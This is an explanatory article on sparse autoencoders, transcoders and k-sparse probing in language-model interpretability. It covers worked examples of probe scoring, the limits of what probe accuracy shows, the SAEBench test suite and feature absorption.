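# Sparse probing as a test of sparse autoencoders and transcoders

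## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and probes

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It is meant to rewrite that activity as a short list of active units, each of which a person might be able to understand. A transcoder is similar but has a different training target. Researchers use both in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. Sparse probing is one way to evaluate these tools. A researcher takes a concept that people can label, such as whether a snippet of code is Python, and checks whether a handful of the units is enough to predict the label.

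### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which this vector runs through the whole network as the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds something to it. A layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. If the MLP receives the vector x, the stream afterwards holds x + MLP(x), ignoring some rescaling. An activation is any vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, so x and MLP(x) are both activations.

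Inside the MLP, a weight matrix turns x into a longer vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to the length of the stream. The entries of the middle vector are the model's neurons. (In newer families such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen the MLP is "gated": each neuron is the product of two weighted sums of x, one of which has passed through the nonlinear function.)

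Some neurons respond to one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns little from knowing that it fired.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. This can work because most features are rare, so few are present on any one token and they seldom interfere with each other.

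Superposition may not be the only cause of mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues also give a small calculation in which a mixed neuron achieves a lower loss than one that fires on a single kind of text. Suppose a text is equally likely to be of kind A, B, C or D, each kind has its own correct next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain about A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Because training lowers the loss, it favours the mixed neuron.

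"Polysemantic" is a fair description of neurons over their full range of activation, but it fits their strongest activations much less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran an automated interpretability test on the neurons of Gemma 3 4B. On each neuron's strongest activations, the neurons scored about as well as transcoder units. When the test drew examples from the whole range of activation, the neurons scored noticeably worse than the transcoder units.

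### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, replaces the neurons with a larger set of learned units. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, of length d, into a vector z of length M, where M is usually much larger than d:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is a latent. A latent is active on a token when its entry is above zero, and for most latents on most tokens it is not. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the latents:

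x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is a direction in activation space, so x̂ is a fixed offset c plus a weighted sum of the few directions whose latents are active. The full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values, which pushes the SAE to use few latents and to keep their values small. The number λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Training uses no labels, so if a latent comes to match a concept, it does so because that helped to reconstruct x while keeping the second term small.

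One latent from Bricken and colleagues illustrates a good result. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron most correlated with the latent responded to a mix of non-English languages, so the Arabic feature would have been almost impossible to detect from neurons alone.

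A dictionary's width, M, is its total number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. An SAE with a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 100 uses about 0.6% of its latents at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on their tiny model, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Width can overstate the number of latents in use, because some stop firing altogether during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in this way without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

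The penalty in the loss has a known defect. Take a single latent whose direction has length one and whose correct value is a. Minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so the SAE reports too small a value even when it has found exactly the right direction. With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best answer is 0.8. Several later designs are attempts to get sparsity without this shrinkage, or to improve what the latents mean:

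- TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models, keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses L0 directly and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes it below the threshold and leaves it untouched above, with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of their size.
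- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train every one of them to rebuild the input on its own.

The k in TopK is the number of latents active on each token. It is unrelated to the k in k-sparse probing, which is the number of selected latents that a classifier may use.

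### The transcoder

A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE: an encoder, a sparse vector of latents and a decoder. Its input is x, the vector that the MLP receives, and its target is what the MLP makes of that vector:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − (Dz + c)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = ReLU(Ex + b)

An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder approximates the MLP's computation and can replace the MLP in the model. A later variant, the skip transcoder, adds a linear path from input to output alongside the latents. The TopK and JumpReLU rules work the same way in transcoders as in SAEs, since they only determine how z becomes sparse.

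Transcoders are useful for circuit analysis, in which researchers try to trace which parts of a model cause which others on the way to an answer. Earlier researchers had suggested the idea, but Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* and tested it on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and later work usually credits them. They were motivated by a difficulty with SAEs. An SAE latent in the MLP's output typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so finding out what activated the latent requires tracing back through all of them. A transcoder latent has only one nonlinear step between its row of E, which shows which input directions activate it, and its column of D, which shows what it adds to the output.

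SAEs can be trained at several places in a model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for example, trained them on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Gemma 2 9B. The choice of place affects what a latent can represent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes the residual stream as holding accumulated information and an MLP's output as the contribution of one component.

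| Dictionary | What it reads | What it must rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAE | The residual stream at one layer | The same residual stream |
| MLP-output SAE | MLP(x), the output of one MLP | The same MLP(x) |
| Transcoder | x, the input of one MLP | MLP(x), the output of that MLP |

The two columns differ only in the last row. A residual-stream SAE's loss penalizes it for dropping anything sizeable from the stream, whichever layer put it there. A transcoder reads an equally rich vector, but its loss penalizes only errors in reconstructing what this one MLP adds.

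### Probes, accuracy and AUC

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label. For a yes-or-no label, the ordinary linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of an activation x, adds an offset, and converts the result, w·x + a, into a probability of "yes". Logistic regression fits the weights w and the offset a to labelled examples, while the language model stays fixed.

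In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a typical set-up. They ran a model on each prompt in a dataset and kept the activation at the last token, by which point the model had read everything relevant. They trained a probe on part of the data and tested it on held-out examples. The labels ranged from easy to rather hard, and included whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a tweet is happy, and whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. If a linear probe does well, the activation contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but the model may not use it.

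A probe can also take the latents z as input instead of x. The training and the two common ways of scoring the result are the same.

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly at a fixed cut-off, usually 0.5. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off changes. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

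Suppose a basketball probe gives three basketball players scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three other athletes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, it misclassifies one player and one other athlete, so its accuracy is 4/6, or about 67%. The AUC is the fraction of player and non-player pairs in which the player has the higher score. This is true of eight of the nine pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 raises the accuracy to about 83% but doesn't change the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

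Accuracy and AUC also differ when one label is much more common than the other. If 95% of examples are negative, a useless probe that gives every example the same low score reaches 95% accuracy but has an AUC of 0.5, since ties count as half. Kantamneni and colleagues report AUC, whereas *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes its probing test in terms of accuracy, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the same thing in both studies.

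### No list of the true concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses, so researchers cannot test a dictionary in the most natural way, by comparing its latents with those concepts. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

With artificial data, an SAE's latents can be compared with the true features, because the experimenter makes up the features and mixes them. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026) with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 latents at a time but only 23.4% when it could use 50. The badly chosen sparsity level made the SAE miss most of the features. The same check can't be run on a real language model, because its true features are unknown.

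The training loss is a poor measure of an SAE's interpretability. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each one. It would explain nothing, despite its ideal sparsity and reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues tried a single measure based on information theory, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed to them. They instead combined several signals, including reading through latents by hand and counting how often each one fired.

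Researchers judge dictionaries by indirect tests, which do not all test the same claim. A latent may predict whether a review is positive, turning it up may make the model write more positive reviews, or the model may rely on it when judging a review. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that each of these claims needs its own evidence. This seems clearly right, since a thermometer can predict the weather without helping to cause it.

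Probing with labelled concepts is the most direct test of prediction. It has the major advantage of an outside standard, since people wrote the labels without looking at the dictionary. But it can cover only concepts with reliable labels, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. A dictionary with 65,000 latents could do very well or very badly on thousands of concepts, and probing would not detect it because no dataset contains those concepts.

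## How sparse probing works and what its score measures

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that can use only k of its inputs. For example, with k = 1 and a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a researcher finds the one latent that best separates Python from other code and predicts the label from that latent alone. The limit matters because a probe that could use every latent might succeed by combining thousands of weakly predictive ones, which would reveal little about any single latent.

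### From neurons to latents

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to study whether a model represents a concept with a dedicated neuron or spreads it over several. They probed for more than 100 concepts, including a text's language and a named person's occupation, in seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Some concepts seemed to have their own neuron, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Others fired on French text. In the smallest model, fixing a French neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly changed the loss on other languages. In the largest model, the same experiment raised the loss on French by only 0.2%.

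In one early layer, by contrast, three neurons all fired on the phrase "social security", but each also fired on many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

Gao and colleagues applied the idea to SAEs a year later, with k fixed at 1. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, fitted a separate probe to every latent, and recorded the loss of the best one:

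score = min over i, w, b of the average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], with p = σ(wzᵢ + b)

Here y is the label (1 or 0), zᵢ is the value of latent i, and σ turns any number into a probability. Lower scores are better, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 scores ln 2, or about 0.69. As a baseline, Gao and colleagues ran the same search over individual entries of GPT-4's residual stream, which gave a score of 0.600. The SAE latents did better.

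That baseline is easy to beat. As Gurnee and colleagues explain, there is no particular reason to expect a transformer to align a concept with a single entry of the residual stream. There is more reason to expect alignment with a neuron, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

The score of Gao and colleagues' SAEs improved during training even though training used no labels. This is some evidence that the score measures something real. But they called the metric "quite noisy" and thought more and better tasks would help. They also warned that it depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural for a model to have.

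### The procedure

Fitting a probe to every latent is feasible for k = 1, but not for every possible set of latents when k is larger. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 10¹⁹ different sets of five. Later researchers therefore rank the latents with a quick statistic and fit one probe to the winners. Karvonen and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both follow these steps:

1. Run the language model on labelled texts and pass its activations through the dictionary's encoder. The decoder plays no part.
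2. Reduce each text to one number per latent, either by averaging the latent over the text's tokens or by taking its value on the last token.
3. For each latent, compute how far apart its averages are on the positive and negative training texts.
4. Keep the k latents with the largest differences.
5. Fit a logistic regression to those k latents.
6. Score the regression on texts that played no part in steps 3 to 5.

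The statistic in step 3 is the absolute difference of class means:

sᵢ = | (1/n₊) Σ₊ zᵢ − (1/n₋) Σ₋ zᵢ |

The first sum runs over the n₊ positive texts and the second over the n₋ negative ones. The absolute value allows a latent to be selected for being active on the negative texts, since the regression can give it a negative weight.

This ranking scores each latent separately, so it can miss the best combination, but in practice the loss is small. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with five other ways of choosing neurons, scoring each by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of positive examples that it finds).

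| How they chose the neurons | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Largest difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in a probe on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the provably best set, with a time limit | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

In the random row, eight neurons chosen at random score within 0.08 of the best single neuron, because almost any small set of neurons contains some information about a typical concept. A sparse probing score therefore means little without a baseline at the same k.

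### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher has four texts about a concept and four that are not about it, and a dictionary with three latents.

| Latent | Positive texts | Negative texts | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 |
| B | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| C | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4.5 − 4.25 = 0.25 |

With k = 1, the ranking selects A. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses the best possible cut-off instead of a fitted regression, and scores the same eight texts instead of new ones. A cut-off of 1.5 on A classifies seven of the eight texts correctly, for an accuracy of 87.5%. It misses only the third positive, where A is 0. The AUC is 0.84, because the missed positive ties with three negatives and scores below the fourth.

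With k = 2, the ranking adds B, which is active on exactly the text that A missed. The sum A + B is 3, 2, 2, 3 on the positives and 0, 0, 0, 1 on the negatives, so the same cut-off of 1.5 now classifies all eight texts correctly. No probe on A and C could do this, because the third positive and the second negative both have activations of 0 on A and 5 on C.

C has the highest values in the table and is active on every text, but those values are almost useless for detecting the concept, and the best cut-off classifies only five of the eight texts correctly. B is active on only one of the eight texts and would be a poor probe by itself, but that text is one that A misses. A and B might be a case of feature absorption, in which a general latent is inactive on some examples because a more specific latent fires in its place. If A stood for "mammal" and B for "pig", A might fail to fire on a text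 about pigs.

### Preserved and concentrated information

In the example, a probe on all three latents is perfect, but a probe on one latent is not. A probe on all the latents tests whether the encoder has preserved the information somewhere, while a probe with a small k tests whether the information is concentrated in a few latents.

Suppose a dictionary has ten latents for Python, each of which fires only on its own tenth of Python snippets. On a balanced test, a probe on one of these latents classifies all the negatives and a tenth of the positives correctly, for an accuracy of 55%. A probe on five latents reaches 75%, and a probe on all ten reaches 100%. A second dictionary with a single latent for all of Python would score 100% at every k. Both dictionaries preserve the information about whether a snippet is Python, but only the second concentrates it in one latent. Which dictionary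 is better depends on the purpose, and a researcher who cares about different kinds of Python code might prefer the first.

A low score at small k may therefore mean that the encoder lost the concept or that it spread the concept over many latents. A probe on all the latents can help tell these apart, but not perfectly. With tens of thousands of latents and perhaps a thousand training texts, such a probe can overfit and do badly on new texts, even if the latents contain the information it needs.

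The latents z cannot contain more information about a concept than the activation x that the encoder reads. Because z is a fixed function of x, any method that predicts the label from z can also predict it from x by running the encoder first. Formally, the mutual information between the label and z is at most that between the label and x. The same is true of a transcoder, where x is the MLP's input.

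But an encoder can make information easier for a linear probe to use. Suppose x is a single number and the concept is present when x is far from zero, so that the values −2, 0 and 2 have the labels yes, no and yes. No cut-off on x classifies all three correctly. An encoder with two latents, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1), solves this. Their values are 0 and 1 when x is −2, 0 and 0 when x is 0, and 1 and 0 when x is 2. Their sum is 1, 0 and 1, which matches the labels. The information was already in x, but a linear probe could use it only after ReLU was applied.

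This gain comes entirely from the nonlinear step. Gao and colleagues skipped that step by probing each latent's value before TopK set most of the latents to zero. At that stage a latent is a weighted sum of the entries of x plus an offset, so their score measures whether a row of the encoder happens to be a good linear probe. Even a probe on all their latents together could not have fitted the labels better than a probe on x.

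### What a high score leaves open

Even if one latent predicts a concept with 95% accuracy, this does not show that the latent represents the concept or that the model relies on it.

**The latent may respond to something that is only correlated with the concept.** Gurnee and colleagues use the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are names of non-politicians, a neuron that responds to anything political will pass the test. If they are random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will pass. The choice of negatives determines which other explanations the test can rule out, and no set of negatives rules out all of them.

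Kantamneni and colleagues found such a case when they examined the latents behind one of their probes. The probe detected the phrase "living room" using the eight latents with the largest differences of means. One fired on mentions of living rooms. Another, according to a description written by a language model, fired on objects and materials from scientific experiments. Cutting the probe from eight latents to the most relevant one raised its AUC by 0.024 on test sentences in a different language. At least some of the other seven had apparently been useful only because of quirks in the original sentences.

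Very large dictionaries make accidental matches more likely. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) argue that among tens of thousands of latents some will correlate with a concept by chance, and they obtained strong scores from SAEs in which they had left some parts at random values. Testing on held-out texts catches latents that matched the training texts by luck, but it does not remove this problem, because a random direction can really correlate with a concept and will then do so in new texts too.

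**The latent may also fire on many other things.** The regression in step 5 fits its own cut-off, so sparse probing does not penalize a latent for firing too often, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* A latent with a value of 5 on Python and 1 on all other text gets a perfect score for detecting Python, even though someone looking at where it is active would see every kind of text.

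A balanced test set also hides how often a latent's activations are false positives when the concept is rare. A latent that fires on 90% of positives and 1% of negatives has an accuracy of 94.5% on a balanced test. If the concept occurs in one text out of a thousand, then among a million ordinary texts the latent fires on 900 positives and 9,990 negatives, so 92% of the texts it fires on don't contain the concept.

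Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron of this type. It identified the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity on the full data. The rest came from section headings, so the label "title" was nearly right but too narrow. The mismatch can be much worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons that predicted two-word phrases with an average AUC of 0.988, even though almost none had its strongest activation on the phrase it predicted.

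**The model may not use the latent.** A model can compute something and then not use it, or it can rely on another copy of the same information. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a French neuron, the loss on French text rose, which showed that the model used it. They also found neurons that predicted a person's gender and occupation, and whether the person was alive, but removing these one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts. Either the model had already computed the fact and the neuron was only reacting to it, or other neurons could take over.

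Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied this gap for SAE latents in four pairs of models and SAEs. They fitted linear probes that predicted the log-probability of the model's answer from the value of a latent. Then they set single latents to zero and measured how that log-probability changed. When it changed, the probe had predicted the direction correctly in only 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activation, were correct in 91–97% of cases.

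These probes had an advantage over the ones in sparse probing because their target was the model's behaviour instead of a label written by a person, but they were still poor at predicting the effects of removing a latent. One reason is that if a latent fires only in the middle of a text, a probe that reads the last token predicts that removing it will change nothing. A more general reason is that ordinary texts only show how the output varies along the directions in which activations naturally vary, and editing a latent can push the activation in a different direction. Guo and colleagues prove that in such a case no statistic computed from the activations and outputs alone, including a difference of class means, can determine even the sign of the effect.

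In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that an importance test ranked first for this task barely changed the probability, while removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

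Sparse probing is meant to measure only prediction. It is useful for ruling latents out, because a latent that fails to predict a concept is unlikely to be a good latent for that concept. It also takes little compute, and researchers can use it to find the few latents worth testing by intervention.

### How pooling affects the score

A latent has a separate value on each token of a text. Suppose that in a text of 100 tokens, one latent has a value of 5 on a single token and 0 elsewhere, and another has a value of 0.2 on every token. Averaging gives 0.05 and 0.2, so the second latent looks stronger. Taking the maximum gives 5 and 0.2, so the first looks stronger. Taking the last token's value gives 0 and 0.2, unless the first latent's one active token is last.

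Averaging thus favours latents that stay active throughout a text, such as a latent for its language. It also obscures what a latent responds to. Gurnee and colleagues note that after averaging, a neuron that fires only on French nouns looks much like one that fires only on French verbs, because nearly every French text contains both, so they checked their French neurons on individual tokens.

The averaged vector isn't very sparse either. If 100 latents are active on each token, a text of 128 tokens could activate up to 12,800 different latents.

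Probing only the last token keeps the test closer to what the model has available at one point in the text, and Kantamneni and colleagues chose it partly because most other probing studies do the same. But it misses any latent that was active only earlier in the text. For example, a basketball latent may activate on an athlete's name but be inactive ten words later, when the sentence ends. Karvonen and colleagues, whose 35 tasks mostly concern properties of whole texts, compared averaging activations across tokens with taking the maximum and found that averaging gave slightly higher accuracy.

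### How latent scale affects the score

The difference of class means depends on the units of each latent. Multiplying every value of C in the worked example by 8 raises its difference from 0.25 to 2. C then outranks A, and accuracy at k = 1 falls from seven out of eight to five out of eight, although no latent has gained or lost information.

Such a change of units need not affect the SAE's output. In a ReLU SAE, multiplying a latent's encoder weights and offset by 8 and dividing its decoder column by 8 leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Most SAE training avoids this ambiguity by keeping every decoder column at length one, so that a latent's value equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. This convention is sensible, but it still favours latents with large contributions over latents that are small and reliable.

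Dividing each difference by the latent's typical spread within a class would remove the dependence on units. In the worked example, this gives about 1.65 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.46 for C, whatever the scale of C. Gurnee and colleagues tried a closely related statistic on neurons, and its F1 was within 0.001 of the plain difference's F1 at every k from 1 to 8. But neurons in one layer may have fairly similar scales, so the result may not carry over to every dictionary.

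Scale can affect the result again when the researcher fits the regression. Kantamneni and colleagues penalize the sum of the absolute weights, which discourages the use of unneeded latents. A latent with small values needs a larger weight to have the same influence, so it incurs a larger penalty unless the researcher first puts all latents on a common scale.

The scale of activations also affects which latents an SAE learns. In a standard encoder, a latent's value grows with both the activation's length and how well the activation's direction matches the latent's row of weights. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this wastes latents, because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. They trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B with an encoder that could learn how much weight to give to length, and the learned weight was small.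 Average accuracy with one latent rose from 0.667 to 0.813, and reconstruction was equally good.

By their analysis, most of the improvement came from latents that the standard SAE had never learned, since many of its latents responded mainly to long activations. The standard SAE did better on only one of their eight datasets, sentiment, where it led by 3.5 percentage points, perhaps because activation length carries some information about sentiment.

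### How the choice of k affects the score

Raising k usually raises the score, as Kantamneni and colleagues found across SAEs of different sizes. The score may not rise steadily, because the ranking ignores overlap between latents. If the worked example had contained an exact copy of A, the copy would have ranked second with a difference of 1.75, and the probe with k = 2 would still have missed the third positive. The probe would have included B only at k = 3. This may be why the methods that consider neurons jointly did slightly better than the difference of means at k = 8 but not at k = 1 in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison.

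The right k depends on the use. Karvonen and colleagues report results for 1, 2 and 5 latents but concentrate on 1, because a person reading a dictionary would ideally find one latent per concept. They acknowledge that a model may spread a concept over several directions, in which case a low score at k = 1 could accurately reflect the model.

Differences between dictionaries tend to shrink as k grows. The advantage Naihin and Stambler reported fell from 14.6 percentage points with one latent to 9.4 with five. In Chanin's experiment on artificial data with known features, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy at detecting a single feature with k = 16, even though some SAEs had recovered the true features much better than others. The choice of k can also change which dictionary scores highest. Among several very similar SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin found that the rankings at k = 1 and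 k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4.

A score that is low at k = 1 and high at k = 3 can also have two explanations. The concept may be in superposition, like "social security" in the three neurons that each responded to many phrases. Or it may be a compound of simpler concepts. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players, which a model could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. Each neuron would clearly represent one property, but none would predict the compound well on its own.

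At very large k, the probe can again succeed by adding up weak evidence from many neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects false statements, sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until it reached 90% with about 1,024 neurons. They thought it more likely that the probe had picked up signs of confusion at an unexpected ending to a sentence than that the model represents falsehood with a thousand neurons.

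## SAEBench: sparse probing among eight tests

Sparse probing measures only prediction, so Karvonen and colleagues made it one of eight tests in SAEBench, a public suite for scoring SAEs. They released a trial version in December 2024 and a revised one in March 2025. Until then, researchers who proposed a new kind of SAE mostly judged it by how well it reconstructed activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues doubted that small gains in reconstruction made an SAE more useful and wanted to test the properties that users care about.

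The SAEBench tests also had to be fast enough to run on hundreds of SAEs. On one consumer graphics card, sparse probing takes about three minutes per SAE after 15 minutes of setup. The slowest test takes 45 minutes per SAE after 45 minutes of setup.

### The eight tests

Karvonen and colleagues sort the tests into four capabilities: concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and feature disentanglement.

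Concept detection tests measure how closely individual latents match concepts that people recognize. Sparse probing does this with labelled texts. The feature absorption test checks whether a latent that otherwise seems to match a concept fails to activate on some examples of it. For example, a latent for words starting with S might stay inactive on the word "short".

SAEBench measures interpretability with a single test, automated interpretability. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and describes the latent. A judge model then uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts activate the latent. The score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents. Ten of the 14 texts are random, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 71%.

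Reconstruction also has one main test, loss recovered. The researcher replaces the activation x with the reconstruction x̂ while the model is running, and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's ordinary loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.3 and 8.0, the score is 5.7/6.0, or 0.95.

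Feature disentanglement is about whether separate concepts have separate latents. In each of its four tests, the researcher changes some latents and checks that the intended thing changes and other things do not:

- Unlearning tests whether an SAE can remove dangerous knowledge of biology from a model. The researcher forces latents that are common in biology texts to negative values whenever they activate. The score is the lowest accuracy on biology questions that this achieves while accuracy on unrelated questions stays above 99%.
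- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. If all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, the probe will partly detect gender. The researcher sets the latents most related to gender to zero and measures how much better the probe then predicts profession on balanced data.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several probes, for example one each for dentists, architects and attorneys. The researcher removes the latents most relevant to dentists. The score is the drop in the dentist probe's accuracy minus the average drop in the others.
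- RAVEL tests whether latents can change one fact about a thing and leave its other facts alone. The researcher copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that removing latents achieves. If removing 20 latents raises the biased probe's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, and a probe trained directly on profession reaches 0.95, the score is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4.

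### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the sparsity penalty. The failure can occur whenever one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction u and "short" by a direction v, where u and v are perpendicular and have length one. On the word "short", the activation is u + v. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

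| | Latents active on "short" | Sum of their values |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for u and v | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One latent with direction (u + v)/√2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct "short" perfectly, and both can use a latent with direction u for other words that start with S. But the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The resulting latent seems to mean "starts with S" but is inactive on "short".

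Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. In one layer 3 SAE, a latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

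They then checked whether the model used this contribution to name the first letter of "short". Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the answer far more than removing any other latent. The large effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent before setting it to zero. The model was therefore getting the letter S from a latent that a person would label "short".

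Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider SAEs and those with a lower L0. They measured it by removing latents and checking how the model's answer changed. This stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the token where the model will answer, so changing the original token has little effect. They also thought their measure missed cases in which several latents shared the absorbed concept or the main latent fired weakly.

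Karvonen and colleagues designed a version for SAEBench that works at every layer and counts partial absorption. It has four steps:

1. For each letter, train an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream to detect tokens that start with that letter. The probe's weights give a direction p for the letter.
2. Use k-sparse probing to find the letter's main latents. The best single latent always counts. Raise k by one at a time, up to 10, and count the added latent as another main latent if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
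3. Take the test tokens that the ordinary probe classifies correctly, and find those on which the main latents contribute less along p than the activation itself contains.
4. On those tokens, compute the share of the SAE's contribution along p that comes from other latents.

In symbols, the score for one of those tokens is

absorption = A / (A + M), where A = Σ aᵢ(dᵢ · p) over the absorbing latents and M is the same sum over the main latents

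Here aᵢ is the value of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. If the main latent contributes 0.3 along p and other latents contribute 0.6, the score is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If the main latent is inactive and another latent contributes everything, the score is 1. Tokens without absorption score 0, and the final result averages these scores over all tokens the ordinary probe classified correctly.

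Step 2 allows for feature splitting, which is a milder problem than absorption. An SAE might have one latent for uppercase L and another for lowercase l. Each is easy to understand, and together they cover the letter, so neither should count as absorbing the other.

The absorption score therefore depends on sparse probing. If step 2 fails to select a main latent, that latent's contribution counts towards A instead of M and makes absorption look worse. The default settings also count any other latent with a positive contribution along p as absorbing, though some of these contributions may be incidental overlap between directions.

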